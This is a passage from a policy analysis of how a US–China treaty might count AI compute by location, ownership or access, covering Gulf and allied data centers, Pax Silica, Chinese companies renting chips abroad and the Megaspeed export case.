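Iran evidently regarded the data centers as part of the American side, but this is weak evidence about who controls them, because Iran was firing at Gulf states that hosted American forces and hit other targets too.

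### Chinese companies in the same countries

The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and supplying telecom networks and AI tools in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and Bahrain. Much of this infrastructure was still running in June 2026.

The Emirates promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. G42 went quite far, removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies. But a promise about AI does not cover Chinese-built phone networks or ordinary Chinese cloud businesses. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the country as seeking to balance its relations with the United States and China. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, talks about the Emirates as an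 exporter of intelligence in its own right, according to Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*. G42 therefore has reason to resist having its output counted as another country's.

Chinese-owned data centers in Riyadh or Dubai would count as Chinese under the ownership test and as neither side's under the location test. The effect on the ratio is unknown because public figures do not include the sites' AI chip counts or their computing power in H100-equivalents. A site that hosts websites and company databases may have few AI chips.

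The Week points out that open models, which anyone can download, let Gulf states get capable AI without relying on American companies. If a Saudi ministry runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips that Humain owns, the compute counts as Saudi under the location, ownership and access tests. The model's Chinese developer cannot use the chips. Beijing may gain influence this way, but a compute ratio is not a good way to measure that influence.

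### American, neutral or partly American

If the Emirates received the full 500,000 chips for one year, all of them GB300s, none would count as Chinese. The share counted as American would depend on the counting rule.

| Counting rule | American | Neither side's |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 1,250,000 |
| Ownership, with G42 Emirati | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Ownership, with G42 American | 1,250,000 | 0 |
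| Access, if G42 rents all its chips to American companies | 1,250,000 | 0 |
| Access, if G42 and local customers keep its chips | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The main arguments for counting the chips as American are who uses them and the risk of evasion. American companies are already looking abroad because of crowded power grids and local opposition. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from a research institute on the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. If a treaty limited only chips on American soil, OpenAI could avoid the limit by renting chips in Abu Dhabi. China could hardly accept that, particularly when American security conditions bar Chinese companies from using the same chips.

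People who consider the chips neutral can point out that the site uses Emirati land, money and electricity, and that the government could shut it down. They can also cite the approved list, which lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a license. Counting those chips as American would add computers to the US total that the United States neither owns nor uses. It would also be odd to hold the United States responsible for every chip it allowed a foreign government to buy.

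Dividing the capacity by user seems the best fit. Chips rented by OpenAI or Microsoft would count as American, and chips that Emirati agencies or companies use themselves would count toward neither side. This would probably put nearly all of Stargate UAE in the American total. The rule would require reliable rental records, which the monitoring that G42 has promised Washington might supply, although China would want to see them too. A fixed discount, such as counting every Gulf chip as half American, would be easier to apply, but the percentage would be arbitrary and would stay the same whether American companies rented a tenth of the chips or all of them.

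Washington would have reason to resist the access test in the Gulf, even if it wanted the same test for chips that Chinese companies rent. The Emirates would also have to let someone verify the tenants, and might ask for guaranteed chip supplies in return. If Washington agreed, it would give up some of the control over exports that makes the Gulf's compute look American.

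## Clouds in Europe, Japan and other US allies

American cloud companies run data centers in Europe, Japan and Australia as well as in the Gulf. But many older US allies also have companies and public agencies that operate their own AI chips, so "allied compute" can mean American companies' chips in allied countries, the allies' own chips, or both.

### Three kinds of allied compute

Most of the computing power in allied countries, by value, is probably in data centers run by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other American companies. Allied companies also buy American chips and rent them out. In October 2025, for example, the British firm Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, including 12,600 at Sines in Portugal. Allied governments own supercomputers too, mostly for research. JUPITER, a European public machine at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia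 chips that each match an H100 in total processing performance (TPP). JUPITER has about a tenth of the computing power planned for the first two Stargate UAE buildings.

The counting tests treat these machines differently:

| Machines | Location test | Ownership test | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chips in Ireland, rented to European banks | Neither side | United States | Neither side |
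| Nscale's chips in Portugal, rented to Microsoft | Neither side | Neither side | United States |
| JUPITER, used by European researchers | Neither side | Neither side | Neither side |

JUPITER is not American under any of these tests. It would count toward the American total only if a treaty included the computers of US allies such as Germany.

### The study of 775 data centers

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much computing power American companies operate outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Most of the data covers projects announced between 2020 and 2024.

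The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then read the news reports, government announcements and industry reports themselves. They recorded who ran, paid for and equipped each project. A company counted as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing power.

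| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

By these figures, American companies operate about $173 billion of the total and host-country operators about $40 billion. The $40 billion includes both allied companies and state agencies, and the study does not divide investment between them. It did find that private, public and mixed projects were about equally common, and that nearly all the supercomputers had at least some public ownership.

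The American share is between 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators is American, and 84 percent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 percent (48 ÷ 64).

American involvement looks larger under a looser definition. Projects with an American company as operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier made up 93 percent of AI investment. All the AI projects that disclosed their chips used American designs. But a treaty that counted chips by their designer would count even JUPITER as American.

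Richardson and colleagues also made a worldwide estimate by adding the share of capacity on American soil, which the market research firm Synergy puts at 54 percent:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

If this is right, counting computing power by who operates it instead of where it is located would make the American total about 40 percent larger. The same calculation with the AI figure gives an increase of 80 percent.

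Both results are rough, and the study calls them initial estimates. Synergy's 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, so it leaves out smaller ones. The sample includes unbuilt projects, misses much of China's capacity, and covers every country outside the United States, not only allies. Richardson and colleagues say in one place that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment, but that figure seems to include Chinese companies inside China. Without them, it is about 49 percent.

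The biggest problem for a compute ratio is that an expensive data center can contain few AI chips. This study counts money spent storing company email the same as money spent on training clusters.

### How little AI compute the allies have

Allied capacity looks much smaller when one counts only AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. France and Australia plan gigawatt-scale projects, but according to the paper, these are likely at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

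The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI put about 15 percent in China, which leaves roughly 10 percent for all other countries. Counting that entire remainder as American would have raised the US total by only about an eighth, whereas Richardson and colleagues' estimate implies an increase of two fifths. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide for an AI treaty because it measures AI clusters directly, although it relies on public reports and may miss many clusters.

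Allied compute is therefore a small part of the present balance, as British and French missiles were in 1974, but its share could grow if a treaty limited only chips on American soil. The Carnegie paper's financial model of data centers in different countries suggests that the time it takes to get one running matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. The United States and the Emirates rank highest in the model, but with a one-year delay the United States drops to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. An American company that had to wait a year for room under a treaty ceiling would have a strong reason to build in one of those countries instead.

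The paper recommends that the United States build with its allies in any case. It argues that American power grids, permits and local politics are becoming obstacles, and that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. A coalition could combine its members' land, electricity, capital and supply chains. The aim is to keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI and using it for repression and military dominance.

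This argument for building more does not address how a treaty would count the result. But it treats allied data centers as part of a common effort against China, and a Chinese negotiator who wanted them counted would describe them in roughly the same way.

### American law and the host's police

A data center in Frankfurt is under German jurisdiction because it is on German soil. If an American company runs it, the United States can also claim authority under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad.

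The best-known example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand even if the data is stored abroad. China has laws with a similar reach over its own companies. However, the CLOUD Act concerns stored data and gives the US government no general power to decide what a foreign data center computes.

The government would need other powers for that, such as export controls or sanctions. In 2026 it briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep ...* (2026). The restriction applied to models rather than chips, but it suggests that Washington can quickly cut off an American company's service to foreign customers.

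Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. Whether Washington could enforce a claim would depend on the company's cooperation and on agreements with the host country, and they expect it would usually have to negotiate. They also note that American operators could support a treaty by keeping records of who uses their chips, checking what AI companies say about their computing, and enforcing limits.

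The host government has more immediate powers. It can withhold a building permit or grid connection, send inspectors, and get a court order against local staff. According to the study, political and regulatory problems in the host country were among the most common causes of setbacks. These affected about a quarter of the projects in Ireland, the Netherlands and France.

A host government can also take over a foreign company's decisions. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car factories ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The Netherlands could presumably do the same to an American cloud company, though it would risk losing services that its government and businesses use every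 day.

The US government has much less control over machines with no American operator. As with G42's chips, it can withhold new shipments and technical support, but there is no company on site that it can give orders to. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

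### Pax Silica and the choice between two camps

The nearest thing to a formal AI bloc is Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding text in Washington on December 12, 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The initiative has since produced two more texts, with different signatories:

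| Text | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and its infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

The figures for August come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Germany, Japan and the European Union as members, but also India and Kazakhstan, which have no defense treaty with the United States.

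The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages joint projects in areas that include "compute and semiconductors". Its signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and want to build trusted data centers and networks. They do not pool their chips, promise one another computing time or agree on any number. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the text a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

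In August 2026, Washington considered making membership more exclusive. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, countries could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives, and signing the declaration was a commitment rather than a subscription. Countries that also joined China's framework would lose access to investment opportunities reserved for members. Xi had launched the Chinese alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. At the time, only Kazakhstan belonged to both camps.

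The November pact, the San Francisco Declaration, has a narrower membership. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed it on November 15. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an agency report based on the State Department's announcement, the signatories want to protect sensitive technology that hostile actors might steal or buy, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications systems. They proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of their national rules.

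The declaration does not name China and leaves open how the members will carry it out, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In a related project, the US State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a system, starting in Panama, that would verify sensitive cargo by comparing customs declarations with shipping records. Treaty inspectors might eventually use something similar to track chips across borders. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had received the money or begun work.

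### Whether membership makes compute American

As these texts are worded, Germany's signature gives the United States no right to use JUPITER, and its operators still decide which researchers get time on it. Pax Silica's members have accepted nothing comparable to the CFE Treaty, under which each country in a group took on a binding share of the group's total and let inspectors check it.

Counting by membership would also produce strange totals. Neither Germany nor the European Union signed the November declaration, so JUPITER would count as American under the longer list and as neutral under the shorter one. Kazakhstan's machines would count for both sides. If a member left, the American total would fall even if all that member's chips stayed in place and kept running.

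Beijing has a better argument about who can rent allies' machines. Pax Silica's members say it is important to cooperate on enforcing technology restrictions. If their restrictions came to match Washington's, American companies could rent freely in Tokyo or London while Chinese companies could not. The draft letter would also help Beijing's case, because American officials describe two camps in it and ask partners to choose. Gromyko reasoned similarly when he said that British and French missiles belonged to NATO's common forces.

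Still, keeping a Chinese company out of a Japanese data center reduces the computing power China can use without adding to what the United States has. An access test will count the vacant chips as American anyway if an American company rents them, and it is hard to see why they should count toward the American total if a Japanese carmaker rents them instead.

An ally's formal promise of computing time could justify counting some of its chips. If Japan agreed to reserve 50,000 H100-equivalents for American laboratories in an emergency, China could reasonably ask that they count toward the US total from the day of the agreement, even if they ran weather forecasts in the meantime. The treaty could require both parties to report such promises and forbid secret ones. It would not need to count the rest of Japan's chips.

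### What Beijing and the allies say

China publicly objects to the coalition's existence. After the November declaration, its Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The state newspaper added that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. Citing a CSIS report, it also said that many middle powers were avoiding taking sides by "joining everything".

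China also objects to the reach of American law. When asked about the new American rule on remote access to chips, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*).

These positions would be awkward for China in talks on a ratio. China would gain if allied machines counted toward the American total, but to argue for that it would have to say that Washington controls them. It would then be acknowledging a bloc that it says should not exist and giving some weight to jurisdiction that it calls illegitimate. Chinese negotiators could reply, as the Soviet Union did for years about NATO, that measuring something does not mean approving of it.

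The allies describe Pax Silica as serving their own interests. The Australian government's introduction to the declaration ties secure supply chains to economic security "in Australia's interests". The European Commission signed for the EU in June, shortly after adopting a package of measures on technological sovereignty. It said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation would contribute to that sovereignty. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the Netherlands joined the same month despite continuing tension over the MATCH Act, a proposed American law on chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML would have much to lose from tighter limits on its sales to China.

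These claims deserve more weight for some machines than for others. Europe's governments can fairly call JUPITER independent, since they own it and decide who uses it, although they would need American chips to replace it. The claim is weaker for a Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, which is on European soil but has an operator subject to US authority. Richardson and colleagues make this point against governments that treat local construction as proof of sovereignty.

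The allies would probably resist being counted even where they have little computing power. If their chips counted against an American allowance, the United States would have a reason to ask them to build less. France or Japan could then lose a data center because of a treaty it had not signed. Britain and France had a similar fear that the superpowers would bargain away British and French missiles.

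### Chinese models on American chips

Some of the American-owned machines run Chinese AI models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary for Fortune by Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), describes how this works. After a Chinese laboratory publishes an open model, companies known as inference providers download it, rent chips in data centers and sell access to customers around the world. At least 16 providers with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

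American policy contains a contradiction, according to the commentary. The US government wants the world to use both American chips and American models, but the spread of the chips makes it easier for Chinese developers to find customers for their models. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign users, so its developers benefit from data centers they could not have supplied themselves. The commentary says this brings Chinese laboratories revenue and adds to China's influence.

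That is a commercial problem for American developers, but it does not make the chips count as Chinese. Suppose a Californian provider rents 1,000 H100s in an American-owned data center in Finland, and uses 600 to run DeepSeek's model for European customers and 400 to run an American model. DeepSeek cannot log in to the 600 chips, train its next model on them or stop the provider from replacing its model. The chips count as Finnish by location and American by ownership or access.

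If the treaty counted chips by the nationality of the model they run, 600 chips would count as Chinese. The provider could reduce that to zero in minutes by loading different models, and inspectors would have to know what every chip was running. Under the same rule, a Shanghai company that ran an open American model on Huawei chips would add to the American total.

The answer changes if DeepSeek rents the 600 chips itself. It could use them to train a new model, test ideas or serve its own customers, so under the access test they would count as Chinese, even if the data center, chips and electricity stayed the same. The American remote-access rule makes the same distinction, since a Californian company that downloads a Chinese model does not count as a Chinese customer.

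## Chinese companies' computing outside China

Chinese companies rent AI chips abroad on a large scale, mostly because American export rules stop them from buying the same chips at home. This was generally legal until November 2026. TechSpot quotes a Singapore data-center executive who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a structure that complied with the rules. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that training abroad rose steadily after Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies using data centers in Southeast Asia.

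### Owning, leasing and renting

A Chinese company can own chips abroad through a subsidiary, but since October 2023 sellers have needed a license to supply that subsidiary with advanced chips. Chinese companies' best-known foreign sites belong to their cloud businesses. Alibaba Cloud, for example, opened its third data center in Malaysia in July 2025, though it does not publish the number of AI chips there. Such a site can switch between serving Malaysian firms and Alibaba's own researchers. Goldman Sachs says the big Chinese cloud companies still earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home but plan to build more data centers abroad.

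Leasing from a local operator is easier. In December 2025, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents, through a Japanese cloud company in a $1.2 billion deal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under five- to seven-year contracts.

Chinese companies also rent computing power from American cloud providers. ByteDance is reportedly Oracle's largest customer, and their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could eventually reach about 630,000 H100-equivalents. On a much smaller scale, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through an intermediary on an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent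 one chip for about a year.

| Arrangement | Location test | Ownership test | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, serving Malaysian firms | Neither side | China | Neither side |
| Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, serving Alibaba | Neither side | China | China |
| Tencent, renting from a Japanese company in Japan | Neither side | Neither side | China |
| ByteDance, renting from Oracle in Southeast Asia | Neither side | United States | China |

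Rented chips are somewhat less useful than owned ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists the drawbacks as limited allocations, queues, slower connections across borders and less freedom to customize the machines. But it says a developer who can rent enough systems may train its models without much trouble. A treaty could therefore reasonably give a rented chip the same weight as an owned one while the rental lasts.

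### What Megaspeed bought and supplied

The most detailed public evidence about this business concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg also described the company as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

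Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The total is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed had, because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions.

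Two pairs of entries show the overlap. The figures come from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

| Ordered by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | Price | Listed among Apex's agreements | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | 2,248 "computing modules" | $445 million |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 44,820 petaflops of capacity | $1.1 billion |

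The match in the top row is obvious. In the bottom row it takes some arithmetic. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's standard rack of 72 GB300 chips performs about 180 petaflops at 16 bits:

249 racks × 180 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

Megaspeed was therefore very likely buying machines to supply computing power to Alibaba's subsidiary. With eight chips in each H200 server, the two orders come to about 63,000 H100-equivalents (18,000 and 45,300). Adding up all four contracts would give about 126,000.

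Alibaba seems to have financed a good part of this. The records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex in March 2025 for 615 modules, or about $3.4 million each. Megaspeed's 249 GB300 modules cost about $3.2 million each, so the deposit roughly matched the likely cost of the hardware. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had also pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024, giving Apex a claim on the machines if the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have funded Megaspeed's purchases with billions of dollars.

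An ownership test would still assign the machines to Megaspeed, because pledging them does not transfer ownership. But a company that pays for a machine in advance, can use it for three years and can claim it after a default has most of an owner's rights.

### What investigators established

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person to check where its chips were going. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which is still open.

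The order for the 249 GB300 modules is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the modules. If it did, a chipmaker's sales records would not reliably show who ended up with the chips.

On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, its parent company, four of its subsidiaries and Apex on the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send them anything subject to American export rules, which BIS will refuse by default. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but does not say that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba says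 it never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

The contract records do not show any hardware reaching China. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. That does not establish that the chips were Megaspeed's. If a chip moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, it would count as Chinese under the location test too, and inspectors would have to remove it from the Malaysian inventory to avoid counting it twice.

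The records also don't show who used the computing power or whether anyone in China logged in. Alibaba might have used it for its own models or resold it to customers in Jakarta, and only the operator's usage logs could show which. A treaty would avoid much of this difficulty if it counted the computing power a company has a contractual right to use, even if the company doesn't use it. Inspectors would then need contracts and proof of delivery but not a record of every login.

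### How much Chinese companies rent

Estimates of the total depend on a few public reports and a lot of guesswork. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

King gets the upper figure by subtraction. Epoch AI's data show that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not rent out their chips leaves about 16 million. American AI laboratories use about 5 million of those, leaving 11 million, and King ends up with about 9 million that anyone could rent. China would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach that number, so it is an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate.

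The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true number is probably near it if those reports are accurate. The figure could be too high or too low, because journalists miss some rentals and report others that never happen. A few contracts make a large difference to the total. The ByteDance cluster at its full planned size would almost equal King's entire lower figure.

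Two other estimates are close to 1 million. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk got theirs from a simulation that repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). All three groups probably relied on much of the same press coverage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

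The estimates differ more on how much these rentals add to China's computing power. The institute estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented, so renting adds 28 percent to the other 3.6 million. King reports that ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million rented would add at least 80 percent, which implies that China has no more than 1.25 million without renting. The institute's total also includes smuggled chips and probably covers a later date.

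Another way to estimate rentals is to start from what Chinese AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and suggests that such a figure could help researchers infer how much Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, and estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000. The remainder would be rented:

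2.8 million − 1.2 million − 0.66 million ≈ 0.9 million

That is close to the other estimates, but the estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rentals would be 1.3 million at the low end of that range and zero at the high end.

Cloud companies could use their own records to work out how much computing Chinese companies rent outside China, but King knows of none that share the figure with the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August 2026.

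### Why the earlier figures may not last

All these estimates describe the market before BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. Operators that already had large Chinese customers may get a license and continue the contract, end it, or split it among unconnected sites below the rule's threshold. If operators ended every rental, the chips would stay where they are, but China's forecast total for the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million H100-equivalents.

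The rule may also have increased bookings just before it took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says some Chinese companies contacted operators about reserving capacity before Washington acted. The Reuters story relied on three unnamed people, and any reservation made then may never have become a working rental. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study of future American controls, treats how strictly BIS enforces the rule as one of its main variables.

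China's total under a treaty with a 2026 baseline would therefore be different in October than in the following March. China would prefer the October date if the baseline determined how much compute it could keep, and the March date if the treaty only compared its current total with a ceiling.

### Minority stakes, joint ventures and shell companies

Megaspeed's nationality is hard to determine. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. In 2023 its name changed and a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its owner. Liang found that one Singaporean was the sole director of both companies and that an interior design firm occupied Swiftdata's registered address. Megaspeed is Singaporean on paper, but the director may not own Swiftdata, and inspectors would have to find out who ultimately benefits from Swiftdata's shares.

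Minority stakes make it hard to decide whose computing power to count, even when companies report their ownership honestly. GDS, a Chinese data-center company that appears among Megaspeed's landlords in Malaysia, once owned all of its international business. In 2024, new investors reduced its stake to little more than a third. Under a majority-ownership rule, any chips that business owned would then have stopped counting as Chinese, although nothing in the data centers had changed.

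Suppose a Chinese company owns 49 percent of a joint venture with 100,000 chips, and a Malaysian company owns the rest. A majority rule counts none of the chips as Chinese, while a proportional rule counts 49,000. If the Chinese company bought another 2 percent, its count would jump from zero to 100,000 under the majority rule but rise by only 2,000 under the proportional rule. The proportional rule therefore gives companies less reason to stop just short of half. However, it doesn't measure who decides what the chips do, since a 49 percent owner with no seat on the board may not control any of them.

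BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule uses an ownership threshold of at least half. If both countries used that threshold to count computing, a venture owned equally by an American and a Chinese company would count in full for both. To avoid this double counting, a treaty would need to require ownership of more than half, or divide the computing of such ventures between the two countries.

### Rentals that someone can end

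A Chinese company's access to rented chips depends on the chips' owner, the host government and, because the chips contain American technology, the US government. This is a problem for the access test, which treats a chip that China could lose access to next month the same as one in Shanghai.

The simplest difficulty is deciding when to count. If a Chinese company rents 100,000 chips for three months, trains a model and leaves before December 31, inspectors who count chips that day will miss the rental. Over the year, the rental averages 25,000 chips, with a daily peak of 100,000. The average best reflects how much computing the company did, but the peak matters more to a government worried about one very large training run. Negotiators could use the average for the ratio and require each side to report any rental above a certain size.

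Revocation by the other party is more serious. In the earlier example of a 4:1 treaty under the access test, China had 250,000 chips of its own and rented 100,000 from an American company in the Emirates, so the United States could have 1.4 million. If Washington built up to that limit and then ended the rental, the ratio would rise to 5.6:1, or to 6:1 if an American company took over the chips China had rented. The treaty would require the United States to shut down at least 400,000 chips, presumably at a time when the two governments were already quarreling.

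China would have good reason to refuse to count chips that its rival could switch off. But a Chinese company keeps any model it has trained on rented chips after the rental ends, so leaving rentals out would ignore a real source of capability. A workable compromise would be to count them but bar either government from ending a counted rental without, say, a year's notice. Washington would then have to give up some of the freedom it has just claimed in the November rule. Without such a promise, China could ask for the right to replace any lost rental with chips of its own.

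### The same questions for American companies

American AI laboratories also rent computing power. OpenAI used an estimated 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says its main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those companies are American, so the US total is the same whether their chips are counted by user or by owner. The choice would change the total in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is due to rent chips that probably belong to G42. A count that treats the chips Tencent uses in Japan as Chinese would have to treat the chips OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi as American.

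The count also has to treat both countries' subsidiaries the same way. A rule that traces Apex to Alibaba in Hangzhou would also trace an Irish subsidiary of Microsoft to Redmond. Tracing owners to their parent companies would probably add far more to the American total than to the Chinese one, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Tracing users to their parent companies would instead help Washington's case, because Chinese companies rent so much computing from foreigners. Each government might therefore accept one rule and resist the other.

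American-branded cloud services in China can run on Chinese-owned servers, so a count by ownership can't rely on brand names. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud there, and Amazon sold its Beijing servers to its Chinese partner Sinnet in 2017. Sinnet's machines count as Chinese by both location and ownership, though customers know the service as Amazon's. If a Californian company's Shanghai office rents some of these machines, an access test that traces users to their parent companies counts them as American, even though the Chinese government can cut off the office's access.

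## The ratio under each counting rule

Public data for 2025 and 2026 can support a US–China compute ratio from about 5:1 to 14:1. The range comes partly from uncertainty about how many AI chips China has and partly from what analysts decide to count.

### What the published estimates count

Epoch AI's data produce both ends of the range. Its May 2025 estimate of where the world's advanced AI clusters were gives a ratio of about 5:1 by location. Its later data go by owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. These are probably H100-equivalents, because the total is close to the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies sold from 2022 through 2025. Most of the 15.7 million belong to American companies. If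 all of them do, the ratio is:

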